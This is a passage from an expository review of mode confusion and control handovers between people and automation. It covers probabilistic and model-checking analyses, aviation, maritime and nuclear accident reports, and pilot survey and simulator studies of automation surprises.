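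Both cars are in the same technical mode as one whose driver deliberately chose adaptive cruise control. But Janssen, Boyle and colleagues treat the three cases as separate modes, because each tends to produce a different belief in the driver. By that count the car has at least six modes, and only one of them fits the usual description of Level 2.

### A worked example

This example uses invented figures. A car has manual control, plain cruise control (which only holds a set speed) and adaptive cruise control. The values of aᵢⱼ below are for one-minute steps.

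| Mode now | Manual next | Cruise next | Adaptive next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 90% | 4% | 6% |
| Cruise | 10% | 87% | 3% |
| Adaptive | 10% | 2% | 88% |

Over a long period, a car that follows these probabilities spends 50% of its time in manual, 20% in cruise and 30% in adaptive. Those shares stay constant because the car enters each mode as often as it leaves it. For example, the share in manual one minute later is 0.50 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.50.

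The next table adds the drivers' beliefs, bᵢₖ.

| Actual mode | Share of time | Believes manual | Believes cruise | Believes adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 50% | 98% | 0% | 2% |
| Cruise | 20% | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Adaptive | 30% | 0% | 5% | 95% |

A miss occurs when the driver believes adaptive control is on but it is not, and a false alarm occurs when she believes it is not on but it is.

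miss rate = 0.50 × 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.03

false-alarm rate = 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015

So drivers are under-prepared 3% of the time and over-prepared 1.5% of the time, or 108 and 54 seconds in an average hour.

The 3% is a share of all driving time, including the time when the driver knows that she has to keep her own distance. She believes adaptive control is on for 31.5% of the time, and she is right for 28.5% and wrong for 3%. She is therefore mistaken for almost a tenth of the time that she relies on the car to keep its distance.

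The result also depends on which beliefs the modeller allows. In a similar example with the same three modes, Janssen, Boyle and colleagues rule out the possibility that the driver believes adaptive control is on when the car is in manual, because the car would slow down as soon as she took her foot off the accelerator. On a downhill stretch, she might not notice that at once. In the invented figures, this belief accounts for a third of all misses, and a modeller who left it out would get a miss rate of 2%.

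They recommend starting with every belief in every mode, adding an "other" category for anything nobody has thought of, and recording a reason for each link removed. For N known modes, the full model has up to 2 × (N + 1)² links, which is 32 for three modes. They kept 16 in their own example. With six modes the maximum is 98, so removing links is hard to avoid.

### Beliefs that outlast a mode

In the basic model, a driver's belief depends only on the car's current mode. This is a serious weakness, because many confusions begin when the mode changes but the driver's belief stays the same. For example, two drivers may both be using plain cruise control. The first has just switched it on from manual. The second was using adaptive control until she pressed the wrong button without noticing. She is far more likely to think that adaptive control is on, because it was on a minute ago and she believed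 so then. But the model gives both drivers the same 10% chance of being wrong.

One fix is to split the mode according to how the car entered it, as Janssen, Boyle and colleagues did with the Tesla. With the transition probabilities above, the car spends 15.4% of its time in cruise control entered from manual and 4.6% in cruise control entered from adaptive. Suppose drivers wrongly believe adaptive control is on for 3% of the time in the first case and a third of the time in the second. Drivers in cruise control are still wrong 10% of the time on average, and the overall miss rate is still 3%. But cruise control entered from adaptive now accounts for more than three-quarters of the misses in cruise control and less than a quarter of the time spent there. A designer who saw only the average might improve the cruise control icon, although signalling the switch from adaptive to cruise is more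 urgent.

Splitting the mode still doesn't record whether a particular driver has noticed her mistake. Within each version of the mode, the model draws her belief again every minute, so she could be wrong, then right, then wrong again for no reason. A fuller fix is to track mode and belief together, so that "in cruise, believes adaptive" is a single state. What the driver believes next then depends on both the mode and what she believes now.

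This changes how long a confusion lasts. Suppose that in the joint model the car stays in cruise control and a confused driver has a 25% chance of noticing each minute. Her confusion will last four minutes on average. In the basic model, a driver who is wrong now has only a 10% chance of being wrong in the next minute, so the average is 1.1 minutes. Drivers could be wrong 10% of the time in both models. Yet a reminder two minutes after the mode change would cut many confusions short in the joint model, while most of those in the basic model would already have ended.

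Janssen, Boyle and colleagues describe a belief changing over time, using the example of a driver whose second pull on the lever did not register. On a bend, she notices that the car isn't holding its lane and pulls the lever again. The joint model can represent that correction by giving her a higher chance of noticing on bends. It needs more data, however. With three modes and three beliefs, the basic model needs 18 probabilities and the joint model needs 81, and in 2019 there were no measured values even for the smaller set. Road studies have recorded cases of confusion, but fitting a joint model also requires data on when each case began and ended.

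In either form, the framework mainly covers errors about which mode is active. It classifies a driver as correct if she knows that adaptive control is on but wrongly expects it to stop for a stationary lorry. To capture her error, a modeller would have to list beliefs about what each mode does and what it requires of the driver, which would again increase the number of links.

### Comparing the machine with the mental model

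Model checking can find mode confusions that nobody has thought of, and to which a modeller therefore could not assign a probability. In this computer science technique, a program searches every state a system can reach and reports any that breaks a stated rule. To look for mode confusion, an analyst describes both the machine and the operator's mental model as sets of modes with rules for moving between them. The program then runs the two side by side.

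In an example from Bredereke and Lankenau, a machine has four modes, but its user knows of only three. For one sequence of four inputs, the machine's outputs match her expectations throughout. For another, the machine diverges from her mental model at the second input, but its outputs don't differ from what she expects until the fourth, so she is confused before anything surprises her.

They also define a divergence precisely, as the machine doing something that the mental model excludes or failing to do something that the mental model requires. A caller who has dialled a number, for example, expects either a ringing tone or an engaged tone without knowing which, so neither surprises her. A mental model can therefore be much simpler than the machine and still be adequate.

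In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) tested the method on an incident from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulators. One crew, in a simulated MD-88 airliner, had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set that altitude, which armed the altitude capture function to level the aircraft off there. Close to the target, the autopilot automatically switched into a levelling-off mode and disarmed the capture function, which the new mode had replaced. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. This cancelled the levelling-off mode, leaving nothing to stop the climb. The captain remarked, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

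The autopilot had several of the features on Leveson's list. It changed mode without a command, an ordinary adjustment had a hidden side effect, and the only sign that the aircraft was now vulnerable was one display window changing from "ALT" to blank.

Rushby reduced the autopilot to two variables, the mode that controls the climb and whether capture is armed. The pilot's mental model needed only one, whether the aircraft will stop at the chosen altitude. The rule to check was that the pilot expects the aircraft to stop exactly when capture is armed or the levelling-off mode is active. A program called Murφ found a violation in about a quarter of a second:

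| Event | Climb mode | Capture armed? | Pilot expects the aircraft to stop? | Will it stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | No |
| Pilot arms capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | Levelling off | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | Yes | No |

Leveson and a colleague had found this problem earlier by examining a specification by hand, and had proposed keeping capture armed until the aircraft reached its altitude. When Rushby made that change, the program found a new divergence. If the pilot told the aircraft to hold its current altitude during the climb, the repaired autopilot would disarm capture while the pilot still thought it was armed. Correcting that exposed another divergence, in which a pilot who pressed the capture button again during levelling off would think the capture was cancelled,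 but the aircraft would level off anyway.

The last repair made the autopilot ignore the button at that stage. The program then searched all seven remaining states and found no error. But the same condition applies to the pilot's mental model, so this result assumes that she knows about the exception. If she doesn't, the repair has added a limit on the operator's authority, which is another item on Leveson's list.

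Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann, whose work Bredereke and Lankenau summarise, model the machine and the user separately, then combine the models and search for combined states that indicate confusion. They also check whether the display gives users enough information to predict what the machine will do next. According to Rushby, they found an autopilot in current use whose display did not.

An analyst must start with a plausible mental model, but people's actual mental models are hard to obtain. Bredereke and Lankenau note that a user's mental model changes as she learns and forgets, and that the part she uses during a task differs from what she knows overall. Analysts can instead construct a model from training manuals or interviews. Rushby considers this good enough because the purpose is to find bad designs, and a design that conflicts with every reasonable mental model is bad regardless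 of who uses it. The search will still miss confusion caused by a belief that nobody wrote down.

It also misses failures of attention and memory unless the analyst adds them. Rushby added one by modelling a pilot who sometimes misremembers whether capture is armed. The repaired design produced no surprises when a light showed the true state and the pilot checked it before every action. Real pilots may check less consistently. Rachid Hourizi and Peter Johnson, whom Bredereke and Lankenau cite as critics, argue that people tend to notice signs that confirm the mode they already believe in. Such a pilot could look at the light and still misread the situation.

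If the program finds no errors, that result applies only to the model it searched. In *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu describe such proofs as covering an "appropriately scaled model" of a system, and Rushby says he has no idea whether the simplified autopilot matches the real one. An error trace is still useful, because engineers can try the sequence on the actual machine.

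The search also ignores how likely a sequence is and how quickly it unfolds. In the simulator, the captain moved the control a tenth of a second after the autopilot changed mode. That left no time to check a light first, so only a change to the autopilot's logic would have helped. If the gap had been ten seconds, the captain might have seen the display change, but the program would have reported the same trace. Simulation can represent such timing, though it covers only the cases somebody runs. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines the two methods to look for automation surprises early in the design process.

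## Accident reports from aircraft, ships and process plants

Accident investigators work backwards from a sequence of events that ended badly, rather than searching for sequences that might confuse an operator, as a model checker does. They use recorders, wreckage, design documents and survivors' accounts. Seven accidents between 1979 and 2017 involved one or more of the three handover failures, and most involved at least two.

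### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris was crossing the Atlantic at 35,000 feet with the autopilot on. At about 2:02 the captain went to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. Eight minutes later, ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. All 228 people aboard died. The French investigation authority, the BEA, set out this sequence in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

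| Time (UTC) | What happened | Who was flying | What the pilots knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, then the automatic thrust control. | The right-seat copilot takes over by hand. | An alarm signals the disconnection, but they do not know the reason for it. |
| 2:10:16 | He is pulling the nose up, and the aircraft climbs. | Right-seat copilot | The left-seat copilot says they have lost the speeds. Soon afterwards he notices the climb and asks his colleague to descend. |
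| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts and sounds for 54 seconds. | Right-seat copilot, who applies full thrust and raises the nose further | Neither pilot mentions the warning. |
| 2:11:37 | The left-seat copilot takes control. His colleague takes it back almost at once, without saying so. | Right-seat copilot again | The right-seat copilot has just said he has no control of the aircraft. |
| 2:11:42 | The captain returns. | Right-seat copilot | The copilots tell him they have lost control. Nobody identifies the stall. |
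| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea. | | |

An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose, but the copilot at the controls mostly kept it raised.

The transfer worked mechanically. The autopilot disconnected with an audible alarm, and the copilot announced that he had the controls. He also had more time than the table suggests. When the BEA simulated the flight without his inputs, the aircraft gradually rolled further to the left, but its pitch and altitude changed little. He needed to make only small corrections.

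He lacked an explanation and a plan. The airline had a procedure for unreliable airspeed, in which the crew switches off the automatic guidance and holds a known nose angle and thrust. Neither copilot called for it. They had not trained for it or practised flying by hand at high altitude, which is the kind of gap Bainbridge warned about. The computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed, but the cockpit screen listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot.

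This makes the accident an unfair transition, because the crew had time to reach the controls but did not understand what was happening. The left-hand speed display was correct again after 29 seconds, and all three displays agreed about a minute after the disconnection, but by then the aircraft was stalling.

The stall warning then became misleading. The computers rejected readings of the wings' angle to the airflow whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so the warning stopped even though the stall had worsened. When the copilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning returned. At least twice, he appears to have responded by pulling the nose up again.

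There was probably mode confusion as well. When the speed readings failed, the flight controls changed from "normal law", which protects the aircraft against stalling, to "alternate law", which does not. The left-seat copilot read this change aloud, but the BEA thinks his colleague may not have taken it in and may have believed that the aircraft could not stall. The flight director, a pair of bars that show the pilot how to steer, also disappeared and came back in a different mode, which directed a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. The colleague may have followed the bars, believing that this would hold the cruising altitude.

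At 2:11:37 the copilots briefly struggled for control, and two minutes later both moved their sidesticks at once. These were conflicts between people rather than handovers between a person and automation, but they added to the uncertainty about who was flying.

### China Airlines 140 at Nagoya

At Nagoya on the evening of 26 April 1994, the crew and the autopilot of an Airbus A300 worked against each other. The copilot was landing by hand when he accidentally triggered the go lever, which starts a go-around, a maneuver to abandon the landing and climb away. Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) gives these times.

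| Time (UTC) | What happened | Who held control | What the crew knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:14:05 | The aircraft enters go-around mode at about 1,070 feet, and thrust increases. | Copilot, by hand | The captain notices and tells him to disengage it. |
| 11:14:18 | The crew engages both autopilots, which stay on for 30 seconds. | Copilot and autopilots together | Neither pilot mentions engaging them. The captain has warned the copilot that he is in go-around mode. |
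| 11:15:02 | The captain takes over at about 510 feet. | Captain, by hand | He knows that the thrust has latched, but probably not how far the tail is out of position. |
| 11:15:11 | He calls out "Go lever", thrust increases and the aircraft climbs steeply. | Captain | The copilot tells the tower that they are going around. |
| 11:15:31 | The aircraft reaches about 1,730 feet and its nose drops. | Captain | A stall warning has sounded. |
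| 11:15:45 | It crashes beside the runway, and 264 of the 271 people aboard die. | | |

While the autopilots were on, the copilot pushed the control column forward to continue the descent. This moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the back of the tail. The autopilot was controlling the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface to which the elevators attach. It moved the stabiliser nose-up to compensate for the copilot's push, according to *Airbus 300B4-622R*, a summary by the US aviation regulator, the FAA. Within about 18 seconds, the stabiliser moved from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees nose-up, close to its limit.

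For a while the opposing inputs roughly balanced, and the aircraft continued its approach. The pilots received no warning that they and the autopilot were giving opposite commands. The commission thought this design feature might have contributed to the accident.

Airbus had designed this aircraft's autopilot to disconnect in most modes when a pilot pushed the column with 15 kilograms of force, but go-around mode was an exception. Leveson lists this kind of inconsistent behaviour among the designs that lead to mode confusion. The pilots knew the mode's name, since the captain warned about it repeatedly, but they did not manage to leave it. The commission concluded that they probably did not understand the automatic flight system well enough.

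The conflict also left the captain with a stabiliser that was still near its limit when he took over, although the autopilots had been off for about 14 seconds. When the engines went to high thrust, the nose rose steeply and the aircraft lost speed. The automation had left him a dangerous setting, much as an outdated integral term can make a controller jolt a valve when it takes over from an operator. The accident therefore began as a contested transfer, which mode confusion helped to prolong, and then became an unfair transition for the captain. According to the commission, he also took over late.

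The commission describes similar earlier incidents, in 1985, 1989 and 1991, in which a crew's push or pull on the column opposed the automation and left the stabiliser badly out of position. In June 1993 Airbus offered a modification that would let a firm push disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode above 400 feet, but classed it as "recommended" rather than mandatory. China Airlines decided to modify its flight computers when they next needed repair, and none needed repair in the ten months before the crash. The commission considered that the modification would have prevented the dangerous stabiliser setting.

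Training had not solved the problem. China Airlines had used a report on the 1991 incident to teach its crews before either pilot joined the A300-600R fleet. In 1992 an instructor in France marked an item on misuse of the autopilot in go-around mode as completed for the copilot, but the commission could not find out how he had covered it. The captain trained in another simulator, from a checklist that did not include the item.

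### Air Inter 148 and Asiana 214

The pilots at Nagoya had identified the mode, but those on Air Inter flight 148 may not have. Their Airbus A320 was flying from Lyon to Strasbourg on the night of 20 January 1992, and they had planned to approach runway 23. According to the FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, they accepted runway 05 instead to avoid a delay, when they were already very close to the start of that approach. Both pilots were new to the aircraft. The captain had flown the type for 162 hours and the copilot for 61, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives.

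An Air Inter A320 near Strasbourg began to descend from 5,000 feet at 3,300 feet per minute, 11 nautical miles from the radio beacon. The normal rate there was about 800. Two miles further on, the aircraft hit Mont Sainte-Odile at 2,620 feet, where it should have been at 4,300. These figures, from RVS's technical summary *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*, imply that the descent lasted only about 43 seconds. Of the 96 people aboard, 87 died.

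The usual explanation is that the crew confused two autopilot modes. Pilots enter the angle of descent in degrees in flight path angle mode, and the rate of descent in feet per minute in vertical speed mode. According to the encyclopaedia article *Air Inter Flight 148*, the pilots entered "33" for an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in vertical speed mode and treated it as 3,300 feet per minute. At 140 knots, a plausible approach speed, a 3.3-degree descent loses about 820 feet per minute, which is close to the normal rate, so 3,300 feet per minute would have been about four times the intended rate.

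If that is what happened, the autopilot was in control throughout and flew as the crew had set it to. Entering "33" would then have been a mode error, and the late change of runway may have left the crew less time to notice it.

But the French investigators never settled on one explanation. In their *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), as quoted by the Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992*, they considered that the design of the mode controls could have contributed, and they did not rule out a failure of the control unit itself. They still recommended that the control panel show the two kinds of value unambiguously. They also wanted the pilots' main flight display to show the target, because its existing symbols gave the pilots a poor chance of noticing that they had confused the two.

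The evidence for mode confusion is stronger for Asiana flight 214, a Boeing 777 that struck a seawall at San Francisco on 6 July 2013. All four pilots survived, so investigators could ask them what they had believed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

The aircraft joined its final approach about 14 nautical miles out, slightly high. Air traffic control then asked the crew to keep to 180 knots until 5 miles from the runway, and it got too high, according to the NTSB abstract reproduced in SKYbrary's *B772, San Francisco CA USA, 2013 (LOC HF FIRE AW)*. To lose height, the captain selected an unsuitable autopilot mode and took other actions. He did not realise that the autothrottle, which adjusts engine thrust, had stopped controlling the airspeed, Aerospace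 News reports from the NTSB's announcement.

So the pilots had become responsible for speed, but they still relied on the automation to control it. The aircraft slowed and sank below the correct path. The Flight Safety Foundation notes two signs of trouble: the thrust levers were at idle and the descent was too fast. Other indications were deceptive. The crew began a go-around below 100 feet, too late for the aircraft to climb away. Three of the 291 passengers died.

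In Janssen and colleagues' hidden Markov framework, this misplaced reliance is a miss. The accident is also an unfair transition, because the automation gave up one task and the pilots didn't notice until only seconds were left. The NTSB's probable cause also includes the crew's mismanaged descent, poor monitoring of airspeed and late go-around. The NTSB listed the complexity of the systems and Boeing's inadequate description of them among the contributing factors, and it recommended better training on when the autothrottle activates itself.

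### Two ships

The crew of the destroyer USS John S. McCain lost track of which control station had the steering. In the early hours of 21 August 2017, the ship was overtaking a chemical tanker, the Alnic MC, in the crowded Singapore Strait. While transferring control of the engines' thrust to the station beside the helmsman's, a crew member mistakenly transferred the steering too, according to Professional Mariner's *NTSB faults Navy oversight, training in fatal McCain collision*.

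The helmsman found that the wheel no longer worked and concluded that the ship had lost its steering. According to the NTSB announcement reprinted by PortNews, steering was available throughout, but at another station, where nobody knew they had it. The crew tried to regain control, but the port and starboard throttles did not match, so the engines pushed unevenly, and someone in after steering, a compartment at the stern from which the crew can also steer, briefly put the rudder to port. Both turned the ship to port, into the tanker's path, and the vessels collided at 5:24. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured.

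The steering was in backup manual mode, which, according to the NTSB, allowed crew at one station to transfer it unilaterally and by accident. Baird Maritime's *NTSB identifies insufficient training, lack of oversight in McCain collision* reports that the mode removed a safeguard against accidental transfers. In terms of the transfer protocol described earlier, authority could move without the receiving party acknowledging it.

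The accident is hard to classify. A computer would have recorded a completed transfer, but nobody on the bridge had claimed control, which is one way of being stuck in transition. The crew was also wrong about the state of the system, so mode confusion fits too. Both stations had human operators, and the computer passed control between them. The case still shares a mechanism with the others, because people can take or lose control through a computer's transfer logic even when they are automating nothing.

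Investigators emphasised different causes. The NTSB put the Navy's lack of oversight first, because it had led to poor training and procedures. Naval Today's *‘Sudden turn’ of USS John S McCain caused fatal collision* reports that Singapore's investigators concentrated on the crew, who did not understand how the transfer worked. The Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* also cites the crew's fatigue, the design of the bridge controls and the decision to move thrust control in a busy waterway.

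A mode change was easy to miss on the cruise ship Royal Majesty. In June 1995, the ship was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, steered by an autopilot that used satellite positioning. About 52 minutes after it left port, the satellite receiver's antenna cable came loose, and the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading alone. The NTSB (1997) found that the autopilot could not detect this change, so it stopped correcting for wind and current.

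As a result, neither the watch officers nor the autopilot had the right position, and the officers did not know that the mode had changed. A lookout reported high red lights, and later blue and white water dead ahead, but according to Professional Mariner, the second officer took no action. At about 22:25 the ship ran aground near Nantucket, some 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt. This was mode confusion caused by a nearly silent failure. Nobody had handed over control, and the automation had kept it after losing the information it needed.

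### Three Mile Island

The operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania took over from automation that was working correctly. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve in the reactor's cooling system stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only whether the valve was receiving the electrical signal to open. When the signal ended, the light went out, and the operators thought the valve had closed. It stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of coolant escaped, more than a third of the system's capacity.

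The emergency pumps had started automatically and were injecting 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators cut this to less than 100. They had learned to keep the water in the pressuriser, the tank that regulates pressure, at a set level. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), they feared that the system was filling up completely. It was instead losing water, at an average of about 320 gallons a minute. The reduced flow fell far short of replacing this, and much of the reactor's core was uncovered for long periods. The commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not cut the flow.

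This was an unfair transition that the receiving party started. The operators were alert and chose to act, but they misunderstood what the plant was doing, so Lu and de Winter's rule that whoever asks for control is usually ready for it fails here. They had more than two hours, compared with the Air France crew's less than a minute before the stall, but the extra time was of little use because their instruments supported the wrong explanation. The commission found that the plant's managers and engineers also struggled to analyse events.

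The valve's failure is closest to a silent failure, which the misleading light helped to hide. The light resembles a cause of mode confusion, because the operators' belief about the machine did not match its actual state, but the valve's position was not a mode of the automation.

### What accident reports are worth as evidence

Accident reports are most useful for showing how separate problems combine. At Nagoya, a hand brushed a lever, someone engaged the autopilots, the copilot's pushes failed to disconnect them, and the captain later added thrust. Any one of these might have been harmless. An experimenter would probably have tested them one at a time, and to think of testing them together would have had to guess that a stabiliser setting left by one conflict could affect the next pilot.

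A flight recorder can show the position of a control surface to within a fraction of a degree and the second it moved, but not what the pilot believed. The BEA could say exactly when the Air France copilot pulled back on his sidestick, but it gave several possible reasons why he kept doing so, including the flight director, a fear of flying too fast and an overload of alarms. The claim that he held the nose up is therefore much more certain than the claim that he was confused about a mode. For Air Inter 148, even the mode mix-up is an inference.

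Recommendations are a poor guide to what caused an accident. The French commission for Air Inter 148 stated in its *Recommendations Concerning the Crew* that it had chosen to err on the side of safety and had not limited itself to direct or demonstrable causes. That is sensible for preventing accidents, but a reader who counted such recommendations would overestimate how often investigators had proved mode confusion.

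Accident reports also cannot show how often handovers fail, because investigators write them after something has gone wrong. If a pilot takes over when the autopilot disconnects, flies level for a minute and switches it back on, investigators will rarely write a report. To estimate a failure rate, researchers need to know how many similar handovers went well.

The BEA examined thirteen other flights on which A330s or A340s had lost reliable airspeed readings while cruising. The autopilot disconnected on all of them, and every aircraft stayed within its safe limits of speed and altitude. Four crews failed to identify the problem, and the BEA found no sign that any of the thirteen had applied the procedure for unreliable airspeed. Nine flights had stall warnings. The pilots mostly kept the aircraft steady or descended on purpose, and then re-engaged the autopilot.

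So a handover very like the one on Air France 447 usually ended without harm, and a crew could fly safely without diagnosing the problem. This is a reason to examine the pilot's first control inputs rather than the disconnection itself. On another flight, operated by the Brazilian airline TAM in 2003, the pilots made violent inputs, sometimes both at once, and set off several stall warnings. Their altitude still changed by less than 600 feet, so even a poor initial response did not have to end in a crash.

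Thirteen safe flights are too few to give a reliable rate of loss of control. If one such event in five led to a loss of control, thirteen in a row would end safely about 5.5% of the time (0.8^13). If the rate were one in twenty, all thirteen would end safely about half the time. The sample was also not random, because the BEA used events for which airlines had supplied enough data and left out several others that it knew about.

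In all of these reports, hindsight makes the right action look obvious and every other action look like a mistake. Anyone who knows that Air France 447 was stalling can also pick out the stall warning as the signal that mattered, but the copilots heard it after another alarm had sounded for 34 of the previous 46 seconds, while a screen filled with messages about other faults.

The BEA's human factors group tried to correct for this by asking whether another crew would have responded in the same way. It concluded that other crews might well have responded the same way to the first, brief stall warning, because crews on earlier flights had also tended to dismiss such warnings as false. It found the copilot's first sharp pull understandable as a startled reaction, but had more difficulty explaining why he kept the nose up. Comparing the crew with other crews is a better standard than asking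 whether they did the right thing, but it depends on having comparable flights.

The Three Mile Island accident can be compared with a less well-known event at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In September 1977, a relief valve of the same kind stuck open there, and the operators also shut off the emergency injection. BTW Media reports that they later closed a backup valve and that the core was undamaged. In Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, one of the Davis-Besse operators recalls that they followed their instructions and acted for the same reason as the Three Mile Island crew did eighteen months later. He has an interest in defending operators, but his account fits the presidential commission's finding about how operators had learned to watch the pressuriser.

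## Surveys and simulator studies of pilots surprised by automation

Readers of accident reports often have to infer what the pilots believed. Researchers can ask pilots about flights that ended safely and put many pilots through the same situation in a simulator. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, then at Ohio State University, did both in the early 1990s. Their *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993) describes a survey, a series of training observations and a simulator experiment, all on the Boeing 737-300.

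The research centred on the flight management system, a computer that can fly the aircraft along a route the pilots have entered, with its speeds and altitudes. A pilot can also dial a single target, such as a new altitude, into a control panel and press the button for a mode to reach it. Small labels on the main flight display show which modes are active. The system offers at least five ways to change altitude.

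### What 737 pilots reported

An earlier survey by Earl Wiener found that about 55% of Boeing 757 pilots with more than a year on the aircraft were still sometimes surprised by its automation. To find out what the surprises were, Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. Of these, 45% agreed that the flight management system still had modes and features they didn't understand. Among pilots with at least 1,200 hours on the aircraft, 67% disagreed with the statement, compared with 28% of the others.

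The pilots also described specific incidents. These were some of the commonest kinds:

| What surprised the pilots | Reports |
|---|---|
| The computer rejected their data, often because aircraft ran different versions of the software | 54 |
| They could not follow how the vertical navigation mode calculated and flew a path | 38 |
| The automation changed mode without a command | 28 |
| The flight director bars gave abrupt or apparently wrong guidance | 11 |
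| They lost track of which target values were active | 10 |

In one incident, a crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control kept them at 29,000. They did not update the cruise altitude in the computer. At the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots while they worked out why. They then started the descent themselves, and the computer took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to the planned path.

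An automation surprise, in which automation does something its operator did not expect or cannot explain, is a broader category than mode confusion. A pilot may be surprised when the computer rejects their data, even if they know which mode is active. Since only 15% of the pilots replied, those who had a surprise to report may be over-represented.

Sarter also watched ten crews learning to fly the 737-300. They soon mastered routine operations, but some could not apply what they knew to unusual situations, a problem psychologists call inert knowledge. For example, a pilot might know how the autothrottle behaves during a normal takeoff but struggle to work out what it would do if she aborted the takeoff.

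### Twenty pilots fly to San Francisco

Surveys seldom capture rare situations, so Sarter and Woods built some into a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Twenty volunteers each flew it for about an hour in a training simulator. Fourteen had experience of computerised cockpits, averaging about 1,000 hours, and six were finishing their training on the 737-300. An instructor acted as the other pilot and as air traffic control. Few pilots had trouble with routine tasks, such as changing the route or flying a holding pattern, but the group did much worse on the questions and events below.

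| Situation | What the pilot needed to know | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a takeoff at 40 knots | The autothrottle will push the throttles forward again unless the pilot disconnects it. | 16 of 20 did not mention disconnecting it. |
| Predicting the mode labels during takeoff | One label shows that the autothrottle is setting thrust, and a later one that the pilot can override it. | 5 expected both labels, 12 expected one and 3 could not predict either. |
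| Preparing for a possible go-around | The mode becomes available below 2,000 feet. | 5 knew the altitude. |
| Leaving the automatic approach mode once it is following the runway's radio beams | There are three ways to do it. | 3 knew all three, and 7 knew none. |

The first and last situations could leave a pilot stuck in transition. In the abandoned takeoff, she pulls the throttles back while the autothrottle advances them, so both are acting on the thrust at once. In the approach, she may need to turn away quickly to avoid another aircraft, but the automation keeps following the beams while she looks for a way to cancel the mode. Six pilots wrongly thought that pressing the approach button again would cancel it.

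In both cases, however, the pilots only described what they would do. Some who had forgotten the autothrottle said afterwards that they could have held the throttles back. Sarter and Woods doubted that a pilot who didn't understand the system would realize in time that this was necessary, but feeling the throttles move might have prompted some pilots to do it. The answers are better evidence of gaps in knowledge than of how many pilots would have lost control of the thrust.

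The simulated flight included one failure, the loss of the glideslope signal (the radio beam that guides the aircraft's descent) at about 3,000 feet. The indicator and the flight director bars vanished from the display, and some pilots took several minutes to notice a problem even though they were looking straight at the display. Sarter and Woods concluded that removing a symbol may be a poor way to signal a fault. They report that 54% of pilots could explain the consequences of the failure, but only 15% knew how these would differ below 1,500 feet. Those percentages fit a group of 13 better than one of 20, so some pilots may not have answered.

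Handing control to the automation caused trouble too. Five of the six trainees and two of the 14 experienced pilots entered a new target at least once without activating a mode to pursue it. This left the handover incomplete, because the automation had not begun to act on the target. Sarter and Woods compare this with instructing a colleague, who would understand that they should fly to a new altitude when given one.

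The simulator results also cast doubt on the confidence of the experienced pilots in the survey. Sarter and Woods found more gaps in pilots' knowledge, and more serious ones, than the survey had led them to expect. One participant remarked, "I never knew that I did not know this." A pilot can work for years with a few familiar modes and never learn what she has misunderstood about the others.

### Why automation surprises pilots

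Sarter and Woods developed their explanation in "How in the world did we ever get into that mode?", published in 1995. Researchers first studied mode errors in simple devices such as word processors, where nothing happens until the user acts. A flight management system can change mode on its own, for example when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or to keep it from flying too slowly. A pilot can therefore make a mode error by doing nothing when she doesn't know she needs to intervene.

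Sarter and Woods's main example from the Airbus A320 is a mode called open descent, in which the engines go to idle and the aircraft descends without applying the altitude limits in its programmed route. A pilot could enter it by pulling the altitude knob, by pulling the speed knob in some circumstances, or just by selecting a lower altitude while the aircraft was levelling off. Sarter and Woods believe the last of these happened before a fatal crash at Bangalore. Selecting a lower altitude at another moment would not have changed the mode, so a pilot who didn't realise she was within 200 feet of her old target altitude had no reason to check the mode labels.

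Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, trace most surprises to a combination of three conditions:

- The automation acts without an immediately preceding command.
- The pilot's mental model of how it works has gaps.
- The automation gives weak feedback about what it is doing and what it will do next.

A surprise begins when the pilot's understanding of the automation's settings starts to differ from the settings themselves, perhaps after a mistaken input or an automatic mode change. The mismatch can then persist unnoticed. Woods and Sarter found that crews usually discover it from the aircraft's behaviour, for instance when it flies through the altitude at which it should have levelled off. By then, they may have little room to recover.

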